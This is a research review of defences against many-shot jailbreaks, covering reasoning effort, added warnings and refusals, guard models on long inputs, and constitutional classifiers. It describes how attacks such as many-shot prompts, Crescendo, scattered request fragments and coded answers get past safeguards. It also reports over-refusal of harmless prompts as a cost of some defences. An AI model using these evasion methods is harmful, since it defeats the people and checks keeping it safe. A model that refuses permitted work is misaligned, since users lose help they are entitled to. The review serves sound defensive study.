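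Most of the many-shot tests used arithmetic and mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags, where the attacker put examples of wrong answers. The attack succeeded if the model copied the pattern, for instance by adding 1 to the correct answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, as in earlier studies, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

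When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by 7, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, worked more often as reasoning increased, and then stopped working. The researchers think that at those low levels the model reasoned too little to follow the attacker's pattern.

This is the most encouraging result against long attacks, but the task was easier than resisting a real attack because the developer's instructions marked exactly which text to ignore. A chatbot receives no such label on a many-shot prompt. One published chain of thought describes the pattern in 22 examples and discusses following it, then returns to the instruction to ignore them. The examples also contained arguments for the wrong answer, so the attack relied on persuasion as well as in-context learning. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that more reasoning can help only if a model can distinguish instructions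 from other text.

Reasoning made less difference on harmful requests. Many-shot attacks on questions from StrongREJECT, a set of requests that break usage policies, succeeded less than 5% of the time. When the team put the questions in the past tense, the success rate reached 25%, and more reasoning did not clearly reduce it. After reading the answers, the team concluded that many of those judged harmful were ambiguous. One, for example, was a general account of how people have plagiarised academic work. This ambiguity may well explain the result, but the study still does not clearly show that reasoning protects against many-shot requests for seriously harmful information.

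Other tests support the general finding. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest level of reasoning, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The success rate of prompts that had already worked at another level also fell as reasoning increased, from 36% at the lowest level to 19% at the highest.

Attackers can try to interfere with the reasoning itself through a "think less" attack, in which the prompt leads the model to reason only briefly. Combined with 64 shots, this was effective against o1-mini but much less so against o1-preview. Developers can easily detect an unusually short chain of thought. At every reasoning setting but the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.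 So although a higher setting helps on average, a long chain of thought does not make a particular answer safe.

More reasoning costs money and makes users wait, but it generally improves a model's answers, whereas most defences make them slightly worse. A developer can also limit the extra reasoning to prompts that look risky, including very long ones.

### Newer models and outside safeguards

None of these studies covers a model released in 2026, and the leading models have changed several times since the studies came out. The many-shot tests by Chen and colleagues are more recent, but the newest models they cover are from 2025.

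Researchers also can't easily tell how much of a commercial model's resistance comes from training, because its developer may screen prompts and answers with a separate classifier that could itself account for a low attack success rate. With open models, they can test the model before and after fine-tuning and attribute the difference to the training. *MTSA*, *MUSE* and both *LongSafety* papers could have made this comparison for any model they ran themselves. Lu and colleagues could measure only what the companies' services returned for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. OpenAI's comparison partly avoids the problem, because a filter that works the same way at every level of reasoning cannot explain why attacks succeeded less often when the model reasoned more.

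## Adding warnings and example refusals to the prompt

Developers can also defend a model without changing its weights, by having their software add text to each prompt. The text is usually a warning about possible attacks or an example in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. Developers can use this method even on models they can reach only through another company's API. The results vary widely. In one experiment, 20 example refusals barely weakened a many-shot attack, while in another a single refusal almost stopped it. Much of the difference seems to depend on where the text goes in the prompt.

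### The two defences tested on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues tested one defence that uses example refusals and one that uses warnings on Claude 2.0, with 256 harmful questions and attacks of 8 to 205 shots. The first, called in-context defence, came from earlier work on attacks with only a few examples. The team recorded Claude 2.0's refusals of 20 other harmful questions, checked them by hand, and put the 20 exchanges before every attack prompt. At 205 shots, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 54%. The reduction was similarly small for attacks of other lengths.

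The harmful examples outnumbered the refusals by ten to one, so the weak effect is not surprising. Each refusal's effect can be roughly estimated from the success rates for undefended Claude 2.0, which rose from 46% at 128 shots to 59% at 205, averaged over the four categories of request. On that curve, a 7-point drop corresponds to removing about 45 of the 205 harmful examples, so each refusal cancelled a little over two of them. At that rate, cancelling the whole attack would take around 90 refusals. Anil and colleagues considered adding more refusals for longer attacks, but thought it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack.

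The second defence, the cautionary warning, worked far better. It used a paragraph of just over 60 words before the prompt to warn the model that the coming question might be a trick, but might also be harmless, and to invite it to refuse if the question went against its principles. After the prompt came a one-sentence reminder to reply only if doing so did not conflict with those principles. With both added, the attack succeeded 2% of the time at 205 shots, or about 5 times in 256, and the rate stayed low at every length.

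The paper's main text attributes the figures to the deception category, but its appendix describes test questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rate of 61% is close to the four-category average at 205 shots (59%) and well below the rate for deception (73%).

The experiment doesn't show why the warning did so much better, because the two defences differed in both the kind of text they added and where they added it. The 20 refusals all came before the attack, whereas part of the warning came after it, immediately before the model's answer.

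### The origin of the 61% to 2% figure

The drop from 61% to 2% is probably the best-known result on defending against many-shot jailbreaking. In their post for general readers, Anil and colleagues attribute it to one of several methods based on "classification and modification of the prompt". They compare these methods to one that Anthropic used to identify questions about elections and offer additional context. A reader could easily but mistakenly conclude that a classifier had detected the attacks.

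In the paper, the 2% figure comes from adding a fixed warning to every test prompt. The only classifier in the experiment scored the answers afterwards. A system that screens prompts first would miss some attacks, which the 2% doesn't account for, but it would leave most harmless prompts alone, whereas a fixed warning affects every user. Anthropic may have combined screening with a warning in its products. The post mentions mitigations already in place but doesn't specify them.

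The warning's effect on the model's usefulness is unknown, and Anil and colleagues left it to future work. All 256 questions were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%.

A later experiment gives a rough idea of the side effects of a similar instruction. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, a system message telling it to refuse harmful requests and help fully with safe ones. Its over-refusal score on XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that look harmful, rose by 5.3 percentage points (±4.3) from 5.0%. Its scores on coding and tool use each fell by 1.4 points, which was within the margin of error. The instruction may therefore have doubled wrong refusals on XSTest while doing little damage to coding and tool use. The warning given to Claude 2.0 could have had quite different effects.

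### One example refusal after the request

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published SafeEnd, a defence that adds a single example refusal after the user's request. The example is a question about getting past a system's security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal, and it stays the same for every model and request. They viewed a many-shot prompt as a temporary fine-tuning, and reasoned that if harmful examples push the model towards compliance, a refusal should push it back.

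They compared SafeEnd with three other defences that work when the model answers and two that need training. The perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. Goal prioritisation, as this team ran it, generates five candidate answers and ranks them. *MTSA* and *MUSE* fine-tune the model on harmful conversations. The table gives the success rates of many-shot attacks on requests from HarmBench, and the extra time or training that each defence needed on Llama:

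| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Extra time or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% | |
| Perplexity filter | 56.5% | 35.5% | 0.9 seconds per answer |
| In-context defence (10 refusals) | 55.0% | 34.0% | 0.3 seconds per answer |
| Goal prioritisation | 52.0% | 31.5% | 7.5 seconds per answer |
| *MTSA* | 28.0% | 16.5% | 5.5 hours of training |
| *MUSE* | 25.0% | 14.5% | 4.2 hours of training |
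| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 3.5% | 0.05 seconds per answer |

The in-context defence did about as poorly as it had on Claude 2.0. The two training methods cut the attack's success rate by more than half, a larger drop than their short training conversations would suggest. SafeEnd did much better than all three. Results on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, followed the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues then moved the same example refusal to other places in the prompt and attacked Llama-3.1-8B again. They also tried Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns:

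| Place of the example refusal | Many-shot attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| Before everything else | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| In the middle | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

The single refusal barely lowered the rate when it was placed first. Ten refusals in the comparison above lowered it only slightly more, to 55.0%, but moving the single refusal to the end lowered it by more than 50 points.

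SafeEnd remained effective as the number of shots grew. Between 32 and 256 shots, the attack success rate never exceeded 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.5% for DeepSeek-V3 or 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If SafeEnd had only raised the intercept of the power law, the success rate would have risen with more shots. The flat results are therefore a good sign, although the team did not measure NLLs, which could reveal a slow decline.

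SafeEnd helped less on the large commercial models, because many-shot attacks seldom worked on them to begin with. The success rate fell from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks in the era of AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should judge a defence by how much it adds to the resistance a model already has. By that standard, SafeEnd lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks by 59 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B but only about 6 on the two commercial models.

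### Effects on ordinary use

Chen and colleagues measured the usefulness of four models with seven tests covering mathematics, science, conversation and long documents. All 28 scores fell with SafeEnd, but none by more than 0.7 points. A fall in every score suggests that SafeEnd does make models less useful, though only very slightly. On LongBench v2, one of the two long-document tests, GPT-4o went from 54.2 to 53.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 63.3 to 62.6.

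The training methods reduced performance more. On Llama-3.1-8B, *MTSA* lowered the mathematics score by 3.3 points and *MUSE* by 2.3. Yan and colleagues, who developed *MUSE*, had found that mathematics and knowledge scores stayed about the same, so the size of this loss may depend on how each team ran the training.

Yan and colleagues had not measured over-refusal. Chen and colleagues did, using XSTest and a set of everyday harmless questions called OKTest. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused:

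| Model and test | No defence | SafeEnd | *MUSE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

SafeEnd barely changed three of these rates and doubled the fourth, which had been very low. *MUSE* tripled Llama's wrong refusals on XSTest.

None of the tests covers a user who teaches the model a task with many examples, though this would be simple to test. If a prompt contained forty labelled customer complaints and a forty-first without a label, SafeEnd would insert a question about computer security and a refusal just before the model labels the last one. This might have no effect, or the model might lose some of what it had learned from the examples.

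Some evidence suggests that added examples can worsen a model's performance on ordinary tests with no attack. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) added eight examples of safe behaviour to every prompt for models that read images as well as text. Average scores on ordinary tests fell from 79.1 to 76.8 for the largest model, Qwen3-VL-30B, and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B. They attribute the drop to the extra material overloading the context. SafeEnd adds only one example, which may be why it reduced performance less.

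Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the examples only when a separate detector rates a prompt as somewhat risky. Harmless prompts would go through unchanged, and clearly harmful ones would get an immediate refusal. This would spare most users the drawbacks of the added examples, but the defence would also depend on the detector.

### Doubts about SafeEnd

Chen and colleagues never explain how the model gets back to the user's request, which is the most important gap in the paper. After the added exchange, the last question in the prompt already has an answer, so a model could reasonably comment on the refusal, repeat it, or wait for a new request. A judge would count all of these as safe, so attack success would fall even if the model had never addressed the harmful request. The good usefulness scores suggest that the model does return to the user's request, but developers would need to know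 how to make this happen to use the method.

Chen and colleagues' theory of why the method works also has a problem. They write that the added refusal shifts the model's internal state at the user's request back towards the region where the model refuses. But in models such as Llama and Qwen, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so text that follows the request cannot change the state at the request. It can change only later states, from which the model writes its answer. The defence may still work by changing those later states, but the paper's equation doesn't describe that effect.

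They also attribute the strength of a single refusal to safety training, which they think makes the model respond much more strongly to a refusal than to any one harmful example. They did not measure this difference. If the difference were the whole explanation, the same refusal should have helped more at the start of the prompt than it did.

The number of shots in the main comparison is unclear. According to the table's caption, every attack used 32 shots. But in the tests of longer attacks, Qwen2.5-7B reached 39.5% only at 256 shots, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 63.5% at 64. The "no defence" row therefore seems to show each model at its most vulnerable. If so, Llama's undefended rate at 32 shots was below 63.5%, and placing a refusal at the start of the prompt, which gave 58.0%, may have had no effect.

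Most of the prompts also seem to have been short. With the defence added, they averaged 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o and 4,357 for DeepSeek-V3, and most of the other models in that list appear nowhere else in the paper. At 125 tokens a shot, GPT-4o's average prompt would hold only about 21 shots. These averages are too low for the tests with 256 shots, whose lengths the paper doesn't report. Prompt length may matter less for SafeEnd than for other defences, since its refusal always sits right before the answer.

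Only one guard model, LlamaGuard-3, classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and it had also helped select the attack examples. Every question in those examples began with "How can I", and every answer was a bulleted list. The question in the added refusal also begins with "How can I". The refusal may work partly because it resembles the attack so closely, in which case it might work less well against examples in another format. However, it also worked against attacks that don't use a list of examples.

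With SafeEnd in place, Crescendo and X-teaming, an attack in which several models plan a conversation together, succeeded 0.0% of the time on all four models and both sets of requests. Without a defence, Crescendo had succeeded on GPT-4o 100% of the time with the AdvBench requests. The much weaker many-shot attack on GPT-4o still succeeded more than 4% of the time with SafeEnd. Another team should check the sixteen exact zeros, although a defence designed for many-shot prompts may happen to work even better against other attacks. The code is public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

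### Why position matters

A simple count of examples can't explain the results for different positions. Zhang and colleagues propose a Bayesian account like the one by Arora and colleagues, but let safe examples count against harmful behaviour. With k harmful examples and m safe ones, the logarithm of the odds of harmful behaviour is

L = L₀ + ak − bm

where L₀ is the starting value left by safety training, and a and b are the average strengths of a harmful and a safe example. For one refusal to cancel 32 harmful examples, b has to be 32 times a. The estimate from Claude 2.0, at a little over two harmful examples per refusal, is nowhere near that. More importantly, the formula gives the same answer wherever the refusal goes, whereas Chen and colleagues found a difference of more than 50 points. A version that fits would have to give recent examples much more weight than old ones.

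Lowet and Kurzeja measured the effect of distance more directly. They put a system message at the start of the prompt and a published jailbreak at the end, with up to 65,536 tokens of filler from a 1908 book about horses in between. Without filler or a system message, Qwen3.5-4B resisted the jailbreak about 45% of the time. Still without filler, a short safety instruction raised this by about 20 percentage points, and a longer message based on the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude raised it by 43.

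As the filler grew, the advantage shrank, and the model eventually did worse with a system message than without one. Without one, its resistance fell to 35.9% at the longest length. Lowet and Kurzeja cite earlier research finding that models attend less to the system message as a conversation gets longer. That would explain why the instructions stopped helping, but Lowet and Kurzeja don't explain why they began to hurt.

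Defences inside the model held up at every length. Lowet and Kurzeja tried three kinds:

- Refusal steering is activation steering with a fixed vector that represents refusal.
- A second method also adds vectors, but learns from training when to add them and how strongly.
- The third adds a small set of trained values to the model's weights.

They trained the second and third on stories and conversations that illustrate Claude's published principles, then subtracted the effect of similar training on material without moral content. They call the results "constitutional adapters". All three methods act at every token, so adding filler to the prompt cannot distance them from the request.

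The adapters harm normal use much more than a system message does, though. The version that changes the weights lowered the coding score from 45.8% to between 24% and 27% in three training runs, and the version that changes internal states lowered it by 6 to 10 points. The adapters and refusal steering also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by an average of 10 to 18 points. A developer who can't accept these losses has good reason to stay with added text and put it near the end of the prompt.

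The filler tests used one small model and one family of attack, which was not many-shot. Harmless text about horses only separates the instruction from the request, whereas a many-shot prompt fills that space with examples of the behaviour the instruction forbids. Many-shot prompts can therefore weaken text at the start over much shorter distances. In Chen and colleagues' test, the refusal at the start failed when only 32 examples followed it, perhaps a few thousand tokens.

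No published experiment seems to separate the effect of a warning's position from the effect of its wording. Lowet and Kurzeja tried 20 wordings of each system message, always at the start of the prompt, and found no large differences. Chen and colleagues varied the position of an example refusal, not a warning. Anil and colleagues put their warning at both ends of the prompt, with different words at each. The single sentence at the end may have produced nearly all of the effect, or it may have depended on the paragraph at the start. A researcher could find out by testing the same warning at the start, at the end and in both places, on the same attacks.

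### Reminders in long conversations

If instructions lose their effect with distance, a developer can repeat them. Rivasseau (2025), in *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, proposes inserting a short reminder into the context at regular intervals. Suppose that the system message has s tokens and the context has l, and that the software adds a reminder of r tokens after every t tokens. The developer's text then makes up this share of the context:

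s/l + r/t

The share of the context taken up by a fixed-length system message shrinks towards zero as the context grows. A 500-token message fills 12.5% of a 4,000-token context but only 0.05% of a million-token one. Adding a 50-token reminder every 2,000 tokens keeps the combined share of the message and reminders at or above 2.5%.

Rivasseau concludes that regular reminders let the developer guarantee a minimum share of the model's attention. This doesn't follow, because a model doesn't divide its attention evenly among tokens. In the test of position, moving the same refusal within the prompt greatly changed its effect, even though its share of the prompt stayed the same. A better argument for regular reminders is that the latest one is never far from the answer. Rivasseau ran no experiments, so nobody knows how often reminders would have to appear or how much they would help against an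 attack.

Reminders suit long conversations better than many-shot prompts because the software can add them between turns. An attacker can put all the examples in a single message, and the software would then have to insert reminders into the user's text, which could damage a contract or program that an honest user had pasted in. Adding one reminder after the message would avoid this and would be nearly the same as the second half of the cautionary warning.

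According to Rivasseau, Anthropic tested a reminder of this kind in Claude between September and October 2025. The "long-conversation reminder" was an instruction to stay objective and watch for signs that the user was becoming too emotionally dependent on the model. Some users complained that the reminders, which appeared every few messages, kept replacing the personality they had established with Claude's standard one.

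Rivasseau takes these complaints as evidence that the method works. They suggest that repeated text can change a model's behaviour late in a conversation, but the reminder was not meant to stop jailbreaks, and the paper doesn't measure Claude's behaviour with and without it. The complaints are better evidence that the method can burden ordinary users. A reminder triggered by conversation length reaches everyone who has long conversations, and hardly any of them are attackers.

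### Attackers who adapt

Nearly all tests of added text against many-shot jailbreaks used attacks designed without the defence in mind. A real attacker can try again after a refusal, and may learn what text the developer adds and where. Work from 2025 and 2026 has generally found that defences which stop fixed attacks do much worse once attackers know about them and adapt.

Lowet and Kurzeja tested three attacks in which another language model changes its approach in response to the target's replies. PAIR makes each attempt in a single message, while Crescendo and ActorAttack work over several turns. These are the approximate success rates against Qwen3.5-4B, with a range for the adapter because the team trained it three times:

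| Defence | PAIR | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 99% | 95% |
| Short safety instruction | 26% | 96% | 90% |
| Longer message based on Claude's principles | 19% | 99% | 92% |
| Refusal steering | 4% | 91% | 88% |
| Constitutional adapter (changed weights) | 0–5% | 65–83% | 47–67% |

The system messages gave some protection against PAIR but almost none against attacks spread over several turns. They had looked much better against simpler attacks. The short instruction had cut the success rate from 76% to about 16% for an attack that tries 75 random variations of a request. The adapter was the strongest defence in the table, but Crescendo still succeeded against it in most cases.

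These attackers respond to the model's answers, but they don't know which defence they face. An attacker who knew that every prompt ended with the same warning or refusal could prepare the model for it. SafeEnd has not been through this harder test. It scored perfectly against Crescendo, while at least 96% of attacks got past the system messages. The difference might be due to the position of the text, since SafeEnd's refusal comes after the latest message. Only a test of both defences on the same model would settle this.

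The tests of SafeEnd and the cautionary warning examined only the final answer, but an attack on an agent can also do damage before then. Mia and colleagues tested several defences that are applied when the model answers, using Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B as agents. They found that an agent's planning, memory and tool use could remain unsafe even when the defence had made its final answer safe. An agent developer would therefore have to add the warning or refusal before each step and check what the agent does there, and the small overhead of the added text would recur at every step.

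## Screening prompts with a classifier

Developers can also use a guard model to score how likely a prompt is to be harmful before the main model answers it. If the score is below a threshold, the system passes the prompt on unchanged. Otherwise, it can block the prompt, add a warning, or send the prompt to a slower and more accurate classifier. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts.

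Many-shot prompts should be easy to catch because they repeat the same pattern up to hundreds of times and most of their content is openly harmful. But developers train most guard models on short texts, and these models are usually language models themselves, so a long prompt can affect them too. Anil and colleagues said in 2024 that they were watching for variations of the attack that might evade detection.

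### Guard models on long inputs

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how well guard models find harmful text in long inputs. They took short passages from 17 public safety benchmarks and added filler from English Wikipedia. The passages were user prompts or model answers, some harmful and some harmless. The resulting 30,400 texts ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, with the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. They tested 13 guard models, which the paper counts as 15 because two appear with both a strict and a loose setting.

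This table gives the share of harmful texts that six of them caught:

| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.73% | 81.27% | 78.59% | 68.91% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86% | 86.95% | 74.41% | 50.32% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.86% | 79.95% | 62.82% | 33.45% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 66.14% | 25.86% | 15.68% | 14.50% |
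| WildGuard-7B | 86.36% | 13.73% | 2.27% | 0.09% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.45% | 6.73% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Long inputs mainly make guard models miss harmful text. Across all 15 rows of the full results, the catch rate fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, while accuracy on harmless texts fell by only 1.3 points.

WildGuard's performance drops sharply partly because its output is sometimes unreadable. At 32,768 words, the software could not read WildGuard's verdict on 39.7% of texts, and the researchers counted these as wrong. A company could flag every text with an unreadable verdict, but some of those texts would be harmless.

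Harmful passages were hardest to find in the middle of the text. For user prompts, the gap between the ends and the middle grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. The real request in a many-shot prompt comes at the end, where the guard model should find it more easily, but at 32,768 words the catch rate for passages at the end dropped from 55% to 31%.

### Separating dilution from length

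As the filler grows, the text gets longer and the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of it. To separate the two effects, Chen, Wu and Hu built a second set of texts in which they repeated the harmful passage until it filled the whole length. These texts get longer without any dilution. The average catch rates were:

| | 256 words | 32,768 words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
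| Harmful passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

By simple subtraction, dilution accounts for about 33 of the 51 points lost and length for about 18. This probably understates the effect of length, because a 100-word passage appears more than 300 times in the longest texts, giving the guard model many chances to detect it.

Most of a many-shot prompt is harmful, as with the repeated texts. Chen, Wu and Hu tested six guard models on 320 many-shot prompts averaging 26,278 words. The models caught 73.6% on average, but the rate fell from 93.3% for prompts of around 4,000 words to 39.4% for the longest, at around 60,000. Dilution is unlikely to have caused this drop, which the paper doesn't explain.

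One of the six guard models, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, caught only 10.6% of the many-shot prompts. In 88.1% of cases, the examples in the prompt led it to reply in a form the software could not read, so the attack worked on the guard model too. Treating unreadable replies as flags would have raised its catch rate to about 99%. This model can explain at most 17 percentage points of the fall in the six-model average, so other guard models must also have done worse on longer prompts.

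The researchers then measured attention in the six guard models, at the token where each gives its verdict, to see how dilution causes misses. The harmful passage's share of attention in the longest texts was between a fifth and a third of its share in the shortest, and the filler gained the difference. The models' score for "unsafe" also fell relative to their score for "safe". Neither change occurred consistently when the harmful passage filled the whole text.

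Attention, scores and catch rates still moved together after the researchers controlled for length, which they describe as consistent with their explanation but not as proof of cause. Hiding parts of the text gave stronger evidence. Among harmful texts of 8,192 words or more, the six models caught 47.8% when they saw the full text and 70.2% when they saw only the harmful passage. They still flagged 24.0% when they saw only an equal amount of random filler, so some of the correct verdicts on full texts may be luck.

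### Screening in pieces

*LongGuard* proposes two fixes that need no retraining. The simpler one splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each piece separately, and flags the whole input if the model flags any piece. This undoes the dilution, because a 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 39% of a 256-word piece.

The other repair adjusts the guard model's attention. The model relies heavily on a few attention heads to find harmful text, with the top 5% accounting for 28% to 52% of the attention on the harmful passage. An attention head gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights proportional to e^score. The repair divides the scores in selected heads by a number τ below 1, so the weights become proportional to e^(score/τ).

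Suppose, for illustration, that a text has 100 harmful tokens and 9,900 harmless ones, and that a head gives each harmful token 10 times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful tokens then receive 1,000/(1,000 + 9,900), or about 9%, of the attention. With τ = 0.5, each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, and the harmful tokens together receive about 50%.

The best settings vary with length, so the system picks them from a table according to the input's length and whether it is a prompt or an answer. If the original guard model already flags the input, the system keeps that verdict. The researchers chose the settings on part of their Wikipedia data and tested them on the rest and on four other sets. F1, used for three of the five, combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right. These are averages for six guard models:

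| Test set | Measure | Original | In pieces | Sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in Wikipedia filler | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot prompts | Catch rate | 73.6% | 100.0% | 79.8% |
| Requests hidden in harmless text | Catch rate | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Long answers, first source | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long answers, second source | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Screening prompts in pieces mostly helped guard models that had done badly. Across the five sets, it raised the scores of two Nemotron models by an average of 40 points, but lowered PolyGuard's by 0.1 and raised Qwen3Guard's by 1.8. It also raised F1 when the filler was chat conversations, code or Chinese text.

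For the longest texts, the guard model processed 2.9 times as many tokens when screening in pieces as in a single check, and 1.8 times as many with sharpened attention. Sharpening needs access to the guard model's internals, so a company can't use it on a model it reaches only through an API.

The more serious cost is false flags. On the Wikipedia set, screening in pieces raised the share of harmless texts flagged from 16.9% to 29.4%, while sharpening raised it to 21.9%. Every piece is another chance for a mistake. If the guard model wrongly flags each harmless piece with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, it flags a harmless text of N pieces with probability

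1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, this probability is 47% for 64 pieces and 99% for 512. Real errors are not fully independent, but the guard models' measured false positive rate also rose steeply, from 34.9% of harmless 32,768-word texts cut into 64 pieces to 75.5% of those cut into 512.

These rates may differ on real traffic. The harmless passages came from safety benchmarks, and many were designed to resemble harmful ones, which makes false flags more likely. But the researchers also removed any Wikipedia passage that one of their filtering guard models flagged, which has the opposite effect.

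The perfect score on many-shot prompts also needs careful interpretation, since that set contains no harmless prompts and a system that flagged everything would have scored 100% too. The result is still plausible, because almost any piece of a many-shot prompt contains openly harmful text.

The pieces in *LongGuard* do not overlap, so a cut can fall in the middle of a harmful passage. The paper doesn't test overlapping pieces. If each piece started halfway through the one before, any passage up to half a piece long would appear whole in at least one of them. But the guard model would have to read about twice as much text, and would have about twice as many chances to flag a harmless prompt.

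Neither form would reliably catch a request that an attacker has split up across a long text, since each piece may look harmless on its own.

### Screening the answer as well

A many-shot attack succeeds only if the model writes a harmful answer, and the answer is usually much shorter than the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens in 1,000 exchanges sampled from Anthropic's chat product. A classifier that reads only the answer therefore avoids most of the dilution and length that cause guard models to miss harmful prompts. The advantage is smaller for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer.

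Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built a system with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. They started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and used a language model without harmlessness training to generate requests and answers on those subjects. They then varied these examples by translating, paraphrasing and adding known jailbreaks, and trained both classifiers on the result.

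The answer classifier scores the text as the model writes it. At each token, it predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the prediction passes a threshold. The model can write some harmful text before then. In a test on about 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, 1.17% of attempts had already produced harmful information when the system stopped the answer.

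Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a single method of getting detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody found a method that worked for all ten. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful attacks. They note that it works on models without classifiers, where the attacker does not need to hide the harmful intent.

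The prototype was too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

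Users who ask about chemistry would notice the blocking more. The model itself refused 3.6% of chemistry conversations from a public collection, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions but only 1.5% of an easier set. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

A classifier that checks only the answer can miss harm that depends on the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the earlier system. Attackers could scatter fragments of a request through a long, harmless-looking text so that the prompt classifier did not flag it. They could also have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt that explained it.

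Such attacks often make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%. The large difference between the two worried the researchers, because an attacker might find a version that makes the model only slightly less capable.

Their solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt first and then checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. When the model puts the fragments together, its answer often gives the attack away. The exchange classifier cost half as much again to run as the earlier pair, so the team went on to build two cheaper systems that send only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. They offered rewards again and counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions:

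| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large, but the evidence on robustness is less clear because counts of 1, 2 and 5 are too small to rank the last three systems. Nobody in the reward programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two systems. Expert testers outside the programme found such methods against the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

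Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. But their own version of the earlier pair refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design. These rates are all low partly because the classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon. A guard model that also had to catch fraud, hate speech and insults would probably flag far more harmless prompts.

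Neither Anthropic study breaks down its main results by prompt length. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking, which is encouraging, but the testers could choose their own methods, so this doesn't show how often the classifiers would catch a many-shot prompt of 100,000 tokens.

### Reading the model's own activations

The final version in the table adds little computation because its first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads activations, the internal numbers the main model already computes for each token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

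For each token t, the probe computes

z_t = w·x_t + b

where x_t is the list of activations, and w and b are values it learned in training. A higher z_t means that the exchange looks more harmful. Because a single token can score high by accident, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training.

The training data labels whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange can begin innocently. Ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score on the innocent beginning. The team avoided this by giving each token a weight proportional to e^z_t, averaged as above, so that tokens that already looked harmful counted most. This weighting also made confident mistakes on harmless exchanges count heavily.

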